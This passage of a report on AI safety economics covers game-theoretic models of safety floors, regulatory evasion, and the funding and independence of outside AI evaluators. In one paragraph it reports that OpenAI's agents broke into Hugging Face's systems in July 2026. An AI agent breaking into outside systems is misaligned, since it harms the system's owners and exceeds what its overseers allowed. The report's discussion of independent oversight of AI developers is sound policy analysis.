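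Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose safe development more often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players often chose unsafe development even at 90%. The researchers added the 10% group later, and their paper describes its results inconsistently. One caption reports less unsafe play in that group than in the others, but the regression estimates and the discussion indicate more unsafe play.

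Players responded more clearly to each other's choices. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafely in the previous round. A player's own first choice also predicted later ones, though less strongly.

The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. When a player had just chosen unsafely and the rival safely, being ahead did not have this effect. The researchers chose these analyses after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm the results.

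The game's rules also gave players a strong reason to take at least one risk, and real developers rarely gain as much from skipping one test. In a race of nine rounds, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one is unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave this game to seven language models and extended it to races with three to five players. They first tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 questions about its rules, the current state of the race and the payoffs. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing only the labels for the two choices, could change how they played.

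The models used different strategies. Two models could choose unsafe development about equally often but respond differently to a rival's choices or to being ahead. Adding players had no consistent effect, so the study does not show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

Pham and colleagues do not treat the language models as substitutes for human participants, and the models' results are weak evidence of how AI companies will behave. The human experiment is somewhat more relevant. Its clearest result is that people take more risks after a rival does. This fits the theories in which restraint depends on what others do, as well as Anthropic's decision to tie some of its safety promises to its competitors' behaviour.

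But a company, unlike an online volunteer, has a board, a reputation and lawyers, and its choices play out over years. It also often can't see whether a rival has skipped a test. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and no regulator could offer money or impose a rule. Every participant also had a rival, so the results can't show how much more safely people would have played without one.

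### Developers that can evade a rule or leave

A rule that applies to every firm removes the disadvantage of being the only one to pay for safety measures, but only if firms can't escape it. A developer can comply, break the rule and hope not to be caught, or move somewhere the rule doesn't apply.

Suppose a mandate requires a measure that costs the developer 15 and is worth 8 to it. The developer loses 7 if it complies. If it evades the rule, it has a 50% chance of a fine of 12, for an expected loss of 6. Leaving the country would cost it 10 in moving expenses and lost sales, so it does best to evade. Raising the fine to 20 increases the expected loss from evading to 10, and the developer complies.

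The higher fine doesn't work if leaving costs only 6.5. The developer would still evade the rule under the original fine, but under the higher one it would leave instead of complying, so stricter enforcement turns evasion into exit. In general, the most that the developer will pay for the measure is

b_D + the smaller of the expected fine and the cost of leaving.

If fines are high enough to prevent evasion, the cost of leaving determines how much the public has to contribute.

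| Developer's cost of leaving | Most the developer will pay | Least the public must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 13 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 8 | 7 |

The regulator would agree to any of these contributions, since the measure is worth 12 to it. If it refused, the developer would leave without taking the measure. The public would then suffer the harm instead of bearing the expense, at least if people could still use the system over the internet or its effects crossed the border.

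A government can make it more expensive for a developer to leave by applying its rule to every system sold in the country, wherever the developer is based. The developer can then escape the rule only by giving up its customers there. This works best for countries with large markets, so a small country may have to pay more for the same measure. Developers also have a reason to exaggerate how easily they could leave.

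### Competition between governments

O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2021) argue that rapid technological progress lowers barriers to entry and lets researchers and firms move to more permissive jurisdictions. This gives governments an incentive to compete through their rules. A government that wants to attract developers can weaken its requirements or pay more of the cost. If hosting a developer brings a country jobs and taxes worth 4, the country could offer up to 4 more than its interest in safety justifies and get no additional safety for it.

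Governments may also each refuse to pay in the hope that the other will. Suppose the developer in the last example can leave freely, so the public has to pay 7, and the measure protects two countries equally, so it is worth 6 to each. Neither government would pay 7 alone, but if they split the cost, each would pay 3.5 and gain 2.5. Like the firms, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the measure goes ahead only if they can make a binding agreement to pay.

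The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that countries face a sharper trade-off between developing AI and making it safe when they think others are not adopting comparable measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country but is hard to apply between states. It notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. A developer can use the same argument when negotiating with its own government, because a government that fears falling behind has more to lose from burdening its own companies.

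Governments also have a reason to help pay for safety abroad. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt point out that an accident or misuse in one jurisdiction can undermine public support for research and business elsewhere. A country with strict rules may therefore suffer from a permissive neighbour's accident even if no physical harm crosses the border.

### Joining an agreement without obeying it

An international agreement could stop governments from undercutting one another, but a government might join without enforcing the rules on its own companies. Suppose membership is worth 2, perhaps because members share test results, and enforcing the rules would cost the government 5 in lost business. If it joins but doesn't enforce them, it has a 30% chance of a penalty of 6, for an expected loss of 1.8.

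The government gets −3 if it joins and obeys, 0 if it stays out, and 0.2 if it joins without obeying, so it joins and doesn't obey. If better monitoring raised the chance of detection to 50%, the expected penalty would be 3, and the government would stay out. Better monitoring would therefore reduce the number of members that cheat without increasing the number that obey.

The government will join and obey only if the benefit of membership and the expected penalty for not enforcing the rules are each greater than 5, the cost of enforcement. Stronger penalties alone drive governments away, while benefits alone attract governments that don't enforce the rules. The number of countries that sign an agreement is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects developers that comply from rivals that don't.

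Members can make joining more attractive by offering one another additional benefits, such as access to publicly funded laboratories or help with the cost of inspections. In the example, each reluctant government would need at least 3 in additional benefits, and taxpayers in the other countries would probably have to pay for them. Without those benefits and a credible penalty, companies in countries that don't enforce the rules avoid the cost of safety, and the public everywhere bears more of the risk.

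## When a rule names one firm, who ends up paying?

Developers deal with business customers as well as rivals. For example, a company that sells a medical chatbot may build it on another company's language model. The company that builds the general-purpose model is called the model provider, and the one that adapts it and sells the product is called the downstream firm. Both can make the product safer, so a law that names only one also affects what the other spends on safety.

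In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a game-theoretic model in which a regulator sets a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that a named firm must meet. They find that a weak floor on the downstream firm alone can make the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

### From the rule to the product

The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the provider, the downstream firm, both or neither.
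2. The two firms bargain over how to split the revenue from the finished product.
3. The provider builds the model and brings it to some level of safety.
4. The downstream firm adapts the model, makes it safer if it wishes or has to, and sells the product.

If either firm walks away, both get nothing. The revenue split comes from *Fine-Tuning Games* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers. In that paper, the two firms agree on a split and then take turns investing in the model's performance. The newer paper adds safety and the floors.

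In the simplest version, the firms invest only in safety. Let x be the safety of the model when the provider hands it over, y the safety of the finished product, R the revenue per unit of safety, and δ the provider's share of that revenue. The profits are

provider: δRy − c_P x²

downstream firm: (1 − δ)Ry − c_F (y − x)².

The coefficients c_P and c_F measure how expensive safety is for each firm. A firm's cost rises with the square of the safety work it does, so doing twice as much costs four times as much.

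In an invented example, R is 2, both cost coefficients are 1, and the firms split the revenue equally. The provider then earns y − x² and the downstream firm earns y − (y − x)². The downstream firm moves last and adds 0.5 to the model's safety, however safe the model already is, because adding more would cost it more than it earned. The provider knows this, and its own best choice is also 0.5. The product's safety is therefore 1.0, and each firm earns 1 − 0.25, or 0.75.

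### How a weak floor lowers safety

Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to sell a product with safety of at least 0.8. The product already exceeds this level, but the rule still lets the provider stop investing, because the downstream firm would then have to reach 0.8 by itself. That costs the downstream firm 0.64 and leaves it a profit of 0.16, so it stays in the market. The provider saves 0.25 and loses only 0.20 in revenue, which raises its profit to 0.80.

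Without the floor, stopping would have been a mistake, because the downstream firm would still have added only 0.5 and the provider would have earned 0.50.

Together, the firms spend 0.64 on safety instead of 0.50 and end up with a less safe product, because one firm does all the work and its cost rises steeply as it does more. The table compares this floor with several others.

| Safety floor | Provider spends | Downstream firm spends | Product's safety | Provider earns | Downstream firm earns |
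|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 on the downstream firm | 0 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 on the downstream firm | 0.01 | 1.20 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 on the provider | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 on the provider and 1.2 on the downstream firm | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A strict safety floor on the downstream firm raises safety, but that firm pays for nearly all of the increase. The provider invests just enough to keep the downstream firm from leaving and takes the rest of the profit. If the floor applies only to the provider, the provider pays for the additional safety instead, and the downstream firm gets half of the revenue it brings in.

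The provider therefore has a strong interest in which firm the law names. If it could write the rule in this example, it would choose a floor of 2.25 on the downstream firm alone. Safety would more than double and the provider would earn 1.69, while the downstream firm would earn nothing. A provider stands to gain from regulation of applications instead of models, though it may also have good reasons to argue for it.

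### Which floors backfire

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simple version of the model, some safety floor on the downstream firm backfires whenever each firm gets part of the revenue. Such a floor is always below the safety level the firms would reach without a rule. In the example, floors between 0.75 and 1.0 backfire. With a floor below 0.75, the provider would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall.

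A wider range of floors backfires when the provider takes more of the revenue. With a 20% share, only floors above 0.9 backfire, but with an 80% share, floors as low as about 0.61 do. A provider with a large share invests more when there is no rule, so it saves more by not investing.

The same floor can also have different effects in different industries. In an example with three downstream firms in separate industries, a floor of 1.2 on all three lowers safety in two of them.

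In a revised version from June 2025, Laufer and colleagues let the firms invest in performance as well. Their condition for backfiring is that each firm would invest in both performance and safety without a rule. This is always true if improving one makes the other cheaper or doesn't affect its cost, and it can also be true if improving one makes the other more expensive, up to a limit. Suppose a firm's cost is p² + q² + 2kpq, where p is its work on performance and q its work on safety, and the market values the two equally. The condition then holds as long as k is below 1.

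If customers paid only for performance, the firms would provide no safety without a rule, and a safety floor could not make things worse. So the model's result that a floor can make things worse applies mainly to safety that customers already pay for, such as a chatbot that rarely gives embarrassing answers. It applies less to a safeguard that protects only people who aren't customers.

### When both firms gain from a rule

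With floors of 0.6 and 1.2, both firms earn 0.84 instead of 0.75, although the rule only stops them from choosing lower levels of safety.

Neither firm can trust the other to do so. Suppose each promises to contribute 0.6. When the downstream firm's turn comes, it would earn 0.84 by keeping its promise but 0.85 by contributing only 0.5, so it contributes 0.5. The provider would then earn 0.74. A provider that expects this does better to invest 0.5 itself, and both firms earn 0.75 again. This happens because each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue.

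The floors solve the problem by making both promises binding. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device and prove that it can work however revenue is split, as long as each firm gets some. Both firms are better off when the provider's floor is slightly above what it would do anyway and the downstream floor rises by twice as much. They suggest this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

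The firms in the example would together pay up to 0.18 for such a rule. They would do even better with floors of 1 and 2, which give each firm a profit of 1. Stricter floors reduce their profits, and the firms abandon the product if the floors rise above 2 and 4.

A rule that names both firms can still fail if it sets the floors badly. With floors of 0.1 on the provider and 0.8 on the downstream firm, the provider invests only 0.1, and safety falls to 0.8.

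These gains depend on customers being willing to pay more for a safer product. Floors of 0.6 and 1.2 raise revenue from 2.0 to 2.4. Of the additional 0.4, 0.22 pays for safety work and 0.18 becomes profit, so customers cover the whole cost of the improvement and the added profit too. If customers would not pay more, the same floors would cost the firms money.

### When the firms can renegotiate

So far, the firms have split the revenue equally regardless of the rule. In the March 2025 version of the model, they bargain over the split after learning what the floor is. The downstream firm can then ask for compensation if the rule puts more of the work on it.

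Suppose the firms follow Nash's rule with equal bargaining power, and the downstream firm again faces a floor of 0.8. If the provider's share is δ, it earns 2δ − δ² by continuing to invest and 1.6δ by stopping. Stopping earns it more only if its share is above 40%. The firms know they would lose a lot of joint profit if the provider stopped, so they set its share at 40%. The provider still invests, but less than before, and the downstream firm invests more, so safety stays at 1.0.

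Without a rule, the provider and the downstream firm each earn 0.75. Under this rule, which applies only to the downstream firm, the provider's earnings fall to 0.64 and the downstream firm's rise to 0.84.

A floor can still backfire when the firms bargain over the split. With a floor of 0.98, the provider would keep investing only if its share were 4% or less, which is too little for it to accept. The firms agree on a share of about 25%, the provider invests nothing, and each firm earns 0.50. Under Nash's rule, floors above about 0.93 backfire, compared with 0.75 when the split is fixed, so bargaining removes most of the danger in this example. The firms still lose if the floor is just below the level they would have reached without it.

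Laufer and colleagues assume in their proof that the firms choose the split with the largest joint profit, regardless of who gets it. In their example, equivalent to a floor of 0.98 here, the provider's share rises from 50% to about 88% and the downstream firm's profit falls to zero. A real downstream firm would probably hold out for more. But the result doesn't depend on this assumption. In the June version, they solved almost 50,000 combinations of floors and revenue shares, and found some floors that backfire under each of three bargaining rules, including Nash's.

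### When downstream firms fill the gap themselves

Tsoy reaches a more reassuring conclusion about minimum standards, in a setting where one provider serves several competing downstream firms. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, and each firm then negotiates a fee for using the provider's model. The firms then decide how much safety work to add and how much to sell.

The firms bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. Both sides can make accidents rarer by training the model on more safety data. Tsoy assumes that the benefit of additional data shrinks as the total grows, while each unit of data costs the same. If a firm's accident costs are L/T^β for a total of T units, and each unit costs it λ, its best total is

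T = (βL/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

The constant β measures how quickly data makes the model safer. If L is 100 and the other two constants are 1, the best total is 10 units. A firm will add 6 units if its provider supplies 4, and 9 if its provider supplies 1.

A floor of 8 changes nothing, because the firms will reach 10 anyway, even if the provider does less. A floor of 15 raises safety to 15. In Tsoy's model, no floor on either side makes the product less safe than it would be without one.

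The negotiated fee also discourages the provider from leaving the work to others. Suppose each of four firms would save 50 by using the model, before counting safety costs. The provider supplies 16 units of data, but these are worth only 4 to each firm because they are less relevant than the firm's own data. Each firm has accident costs of 10 and spends 6 on data, so its net gain is 34. With equal bargaining power, the provider gets half of this, 17, as a fee on top of the cost of running the model.

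If the provider stopped investing, the model's basic safety would be worth only 1 to each firm, which would then have to spend 9 on data. Each fee would fall by 1.5. The provider would save 3.75 on data, at 0.25 per unit, but lose 6 in fees, so it keeps investing.

The fee also spreads the cost of a rule almost automatically between the provider and the downstream firms, although the rule mentions only the downstream firms. Under the floor of 15, each firm spends 5 more on data and saves 3.33 on accidents, for a net loss of 1.67. The provider's fee falls by half of that loss.

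### Too little work by the provider

As in Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms in Tsoy's model could do better together. The provider's data helps all four firms, but the provider gets back only half of what they save. In the example, it supplies 16 units, though the industry would do best with 64, worth 8 to each firm. With 64 units, the firms would save another 16 in total on their own data and pay 8 more in fees. The provider stops at 16 units because it would have to spend 12 more on data to earn those 8 in fees.

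The firms would gain 8, so they would be willing to pay the provider another 4 to cover its loss. Separate fee negotiations don't produce that payment, because each firm wants the others to make it.

A floor of 64 units on the provider would solve the problem, but the provider would lose 4 while the firms gained 8. The product would be no safer, because each firm would cut its own data from 6 units to 2 and the total would stay at 10. In this example, a rule for the provider raises safety only if it requires more than 100 units, which are worth 10 to each firm. A lower floor only changes who does the work, though it saves the industry money overall.

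The type of fee matters too. The example assumes a subscription fee, which doesn't grow with use. A fee for each token, the small unit of text that a model processes, makes the firms use the model less. Tsoy finds that the provider then earns less and invests less in safety than it would with a subscription.

A firm with fewer accidents can take business from its rivals, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would be best for their joint profit. But stronger competition also reduces the profits firms can protect by preventing accidents, so total investment may fall.

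### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the fact that a floor doesn't backfire in Tsoy's model to two differences from Laufer and colleagues' work. They use a stylized model in which safety costs rise with the square of the work done, and they don't directly model competition or bargaining. The shape of the costs and benefits seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' example, without a floor, the downstream firm adds 0.5 whatever the provider does. With a floor, it has to do more when the provider does less. In Tsoy's model, the firms make up any shortfall even without a floor, so a floor gives the provider no new way to shift work to the downstream firm.

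Competition is probably not the main reason, because each firm in Tsoy's analysis chooses its safety data regardless of how much its rivals collect. Bargaining alone is not enough either, since weak floors can still backfire when Laufer and colleagues' firms bargain. But the timing of the bargain matters, because their firms agree on a split before the provider invests, so the provider can cut its spending without losing any of its share. Tsoy's firms negotiate after the investment and pay less for a model that needs more work.

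How dangerous weak rules are depends on how downstream firms respond when a provider spends less on safety. Weak rules are mostly harmless if those firms make up the difference, but more dangerous if they add a fixed amount of work regardless or can't access the parts of the model that need fixing. Both papers are purely theoretical and don't test how firms actually respond. Contracts could offer some evidence, because a provider whose price is fixed for years has more to gain from cutting its safety work than one that renegotiates often.

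Tsoy's result is also limited in scope, because the model covers common, relatively minor errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare also omits harm to consumers from accidents, although an appendix considers it. Firms in the model add safety measures because accidents cost them money. If a failure would mostly hurt people outside the market, L would be small and the firms would add little or nothing, so a floor would be the main source of safety.

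Neither paper settles whether a weak minimum standard for safeguards against catastrophic misuse does harm. They do suggest that a rule binding only downstream firms gives the provider little reason to help unless the provider's price depends on how much work it leaves to those firms.

### A rule about openness

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a related game to study rules that favour open models, such as the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. In the game, the provider chooses how open to make its model on a scale from 0 to 1, and pays a penalty if its choice falls below the regulator's threshold. The downstream firm then improves the model.

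Opening a model shifts running costs from the provider to the downstream firm. The provider runs a closed model on its own servers, while a downstream firm that uses an open model pays to run it. At an openness of 0.25, the provider bears three quarters of these costs, and at 0.75 it bears one quarter. But a more open provider also spends more on releasing the model and gives up some of its income, in return for a better reputation. An open model is also cheaper for the downstream firm to adapt.

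Qiu and colleagues conclude that the model's initial performance determines whether a higher penalty or a higher threshold does more to change the provider's decision. Without regulation, providers of strong models tend to keep them closed because they can charge for access. A penalty has to outweigh that income, or the provider will pay it and keep the model closed.

### What a regulator with money could add

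All three papers treat the regulator as an outsider that sets the rules without bargaining with the firms or pursuing interests of its own. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement. After the paper on backfiring appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laufer cautioned in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

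Tsoy comes closest to including a regulator that pays, by considering subsidies for safety investment. In the example with four firms, the government could pay half the price of the provider's data. The provider would then supply 64 units, which would cost the government almost 8. The firms would gain 8, so a fixed levy of just under 2 on each firm could cover the subsidy. The provider would gain almost 4, and taxpayers would pay nothing. Total safety would still be 10, so the case for this subsidy is that it saves the industry money.

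Public money can raise safety in Laufer and colleagues' model, but it isn't always necessary. If the government reimbursed half of the provider's safety spending, safety in the two-firm example would rise from 1.0 to 1.5, at a public cost of 0.5. Safety floors of 0.75 for the provider and 1.5 for the downstream firm would achieve the same safety at no public cost, and both firms would earn more than they did without a rule. Unlike the floors, though, the subsidy can't drive the firms out of the market if the regulator misjudges their costs.

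If a standard is very demanding, someone other than the two firms has to pay part of the cost. Reaching a safety level of 5 would cost the firms at least 12.5 and bring in only 10, so they would abandon the product unless the public paid at least 2.5.

In these models, the firms treat the floor as final. If the regulator might relent, as in the environmental cases described earlier, even a provider that the law doesn't name could exploit this. It could do so little that the downstream firm couldn't comply and would be left to ask for relief.

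## Who pays for AI safety work in practice?

Private donors fund much of the outside testing of advanced AI systems, while governments pay for a few public institutes and developers pay for their own safety work. Most of the models in this report leave out donors and include only the industry and the government as possible payers.

### Public budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute is the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI models, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column published in Mint in September 2026. According to the column, the institute got £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. Both figures can be right if the £240 million covers three or four years. The equivalent US agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year by the same account. These figures come from a columnist and may not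 match the official budgets, but the UK institute would still have the larger budget even if they were off by a good deal.

The British institute has no enforcement powers, and developers work with it voluntarily. British taxpayers therefore pay for the tests, while the developer bears only the cost of cooperating. Other countries also benefit if the tests make a model safer, which may give their governments a reason to keep their own agencies small.

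### Donations and unpaid work

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 (CNBC, 2026). In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Commitments can cover several years, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but METR's funding has clearly grown fast.

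METR's listed supporters include the Audacious Project, which channels large donations to nonprofits, and foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts. The British institute is also a donor, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by or at the direction of employees of leading developers. The companies do give it free use of their models, which METR describes as "significant free tokens".

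The research group Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations, but it also takes money from government agencies and large AI companies, including Google. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC.

Donors are the outside funder in the earlier discussion of cost sharing. Their money helps a safety measure go ahead, but it also lets both developers and regulators avoid paying. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR helped to investigate and, according to CNBC, took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI and the public both got an outside report without having to pay the investigators.

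Unpaid work has limits. CNBC puts METR's full-time staff at fewer than 50. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. More money would have helped with that, but not with the limited time on site. OpenAI at first gave the team two days, and the visits eventually totaled six days.

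### What developers pay

The largest published figure for outside evaluation comes from a developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or 20 times the reported budget of the US agency.

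The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the companies. The billion dollars is an expectation, and "building capacity" could include training staff or developing services that Accenture will sell to others. The figure also doesn't show how much will go towards examining Anthropic's own models.

Some developers pay in kind. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in December 2026, in which the nonprofit will review the company's internal tests. Transluce will take no fee, but OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Transluce does not say how much this support is worth.

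Most of what developers spend on safety probably goes on their own staff, computing power and safeguards, but no leading developer appears to publish its total spending or what it loses by delaying a release. The dispute over how much computing power OpenAI gave its safety team, described earlier, shows how hard it is for outsiders to check even a specific promise. A government that wanted to subsidize only additional safety work would need developers' spending figures to tell new spending from old.

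### Laws and proposals compared

Most of the laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026 would make the developer pay first, though they differ in what it has to pay for. The table shows the position in late November 2026.

| Law or proposal | What it provides for | Who pays first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | The developer | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California's two auditor laws | Standards for verification organizations and a registry of auditors | Whoever hires the auditor | Signed in September 2026 |
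| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, testing and documentation for sensitive uses of AI | Mainly the company that sells the system | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Annual audits, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | The developer | Before Congress |
| Gottheimer's approach | Government review of the most advanced models | The government, unless it charges fees | Proposal |
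| Hassabis's standards body | Testing before release | Mostly the industry | Proposal |
| White House accord | Assessment by an outside auditor or evaluator | Left open | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |

The federal government relies largely on voluntary measures while several states impose binding ones, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, which will probably cost developers more than publishing a document. The delay gives developers time to prepare, or to persuade the state to relent, as carmakers did over American emission standards.

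Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes two of California's newer laws on auditors. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry. Governor Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to host evaluators. Such a requirement would do more than the registry to determine who pays.

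The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the federal bills. The following summary comes from Amuse on X, a commentary newsletter that is sceptical of the bill. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit of whether they follow it. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years would also have to retain a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework itself is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The Department of Commerce would license these organizations, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would study the market for them every year.

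Under the bill, developers would thus pay for the assessments and taxpayers would pay for supervising the assessors. This division is similar to the one in the regulatory markets described earlier, except that in Bova and colleagues' main model the government also pays the private regulators.

Waiting for an assessment may burden a developer more than the fee does. Amuse on X argues that if only a few organizations qualify as assessors and each takes months to schedule, the shortage will restrict AI development as effectively as a ban. It suggests publishing waiting times and letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another. Both measures seem inexpensive compared with a delayed release. A shortage would also weaken a developer's bargaining position with its assessor, because the developer couldn't easily find another.

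Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough. According to CNBC, OpenAI has told a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act that it supports the provision on verification organizations. OpenAI may think licensed private assessors are the better policy, and it may also prefer them to a government agency that could refuse a release.

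Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a third arrangement in July 2026, based on a new standards body. Its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", according to his essay, quoted in Tech Trenches' critical commentary *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*. Developers would at first voluntarily share their most advanced models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the procedure was shown to work, they could be required to pass its assessment before selling in the United States. Startups and academics whose models fell below the threshold would be exempt. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's proposal for a federal agency that could block releases from the start.

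Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on the same template, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop that plan and that the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee the body. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, but there was no sign of that by late November.

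The White House accord of 29 September gives the least guidance on cost. According to CNBC, the one-page document makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and encourages it to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. This most naturally means that companies will pay, but the accord does not specify how. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that paid nothing would face no legal penalty.

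### Paying one's own examiner

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to report leniently. Suppose it earns 5 a year from a contract that could run for another four years, for a total of 20. If an honest but unfavourable report raises the chance of losing that contract from 10% to 50%, the report costs the evaluator 8 in expected fees. The evaluator will still be honest if it expects to lose more than that from being caught giving a lenient verdict, but nobody may ever discover what it left out.

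The usual cautionary example is the bond-rating market, where bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted before the 2008 financial crisis. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating that mistake. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that helped draft language for the FRONTIER Act. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could start "rubber-stamping".

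Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the same concern, which Anthropic partly concedes. It is paying Accenture directly for the evaluation work because the work is urgent, but says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the two firms have had a joint business group since a partnership they announced in December 2025. The article also cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

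Accenture's size gives it some independence, because losing one evaluation contract would hardly threaten it, while a small firm could fail. But an unfavourable report would also put at risk its wider business with Anthropic, which may be worth more than the contract. Accenture does not seem to meet the standard Anthropic set out a month later. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

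Refusing payment from developers removes only part of the problem, because evaluators also need access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who was behind both auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator funded by donations can feel this pressure as strongly as one funded by fees. For that evaluator, the 8 at stake in the example above would be the value of future access.

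The terms of access vary a lot. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. Other evaluators are on lower tiers, and those on the lowest need approval to publish.

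The evaluator Transluce must get approval for each staff member it embeds at OpenAI, and it cannot publish results about models used only internally. It can report which access requests OpenAI refused. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, another evaluator. Under those terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

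Evaluators also need developers' employees to be willing to talk to them. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, a dispute like this could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators, and no change in funding would fix that.

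SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The point about authority is the strongest, because social ties can bias a report, but a company that controls an evaluator's access can prevent the report from being written. Even so, an evaluator that can publish its findings without approval has some power, since a developer that expelled it would have to explain why.

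### What FINRA's record shows

Hassabis modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, member-funded organization that polices American brokerages under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Tech Trenches, FINRA had operating revenue of $1.62 billion in 2024, including $958.8 million in regulatory revenue from member firms. Fines brought in another $66 million.

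A brokerage can't take its fees from FINRA to a more lenient examiner, so FINRA avoids the worst feature of the bond-rating market. Members may still influence FINRA as a group, because an industry that provides most of a regulator's money has some say in how large and strict the regulator becomes.

Tech Trenches takes its evidence of leniency from Andrew Tuch, a law professor who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. He found that FINRA had sanctioned 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered securities offering. Tuch called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure.

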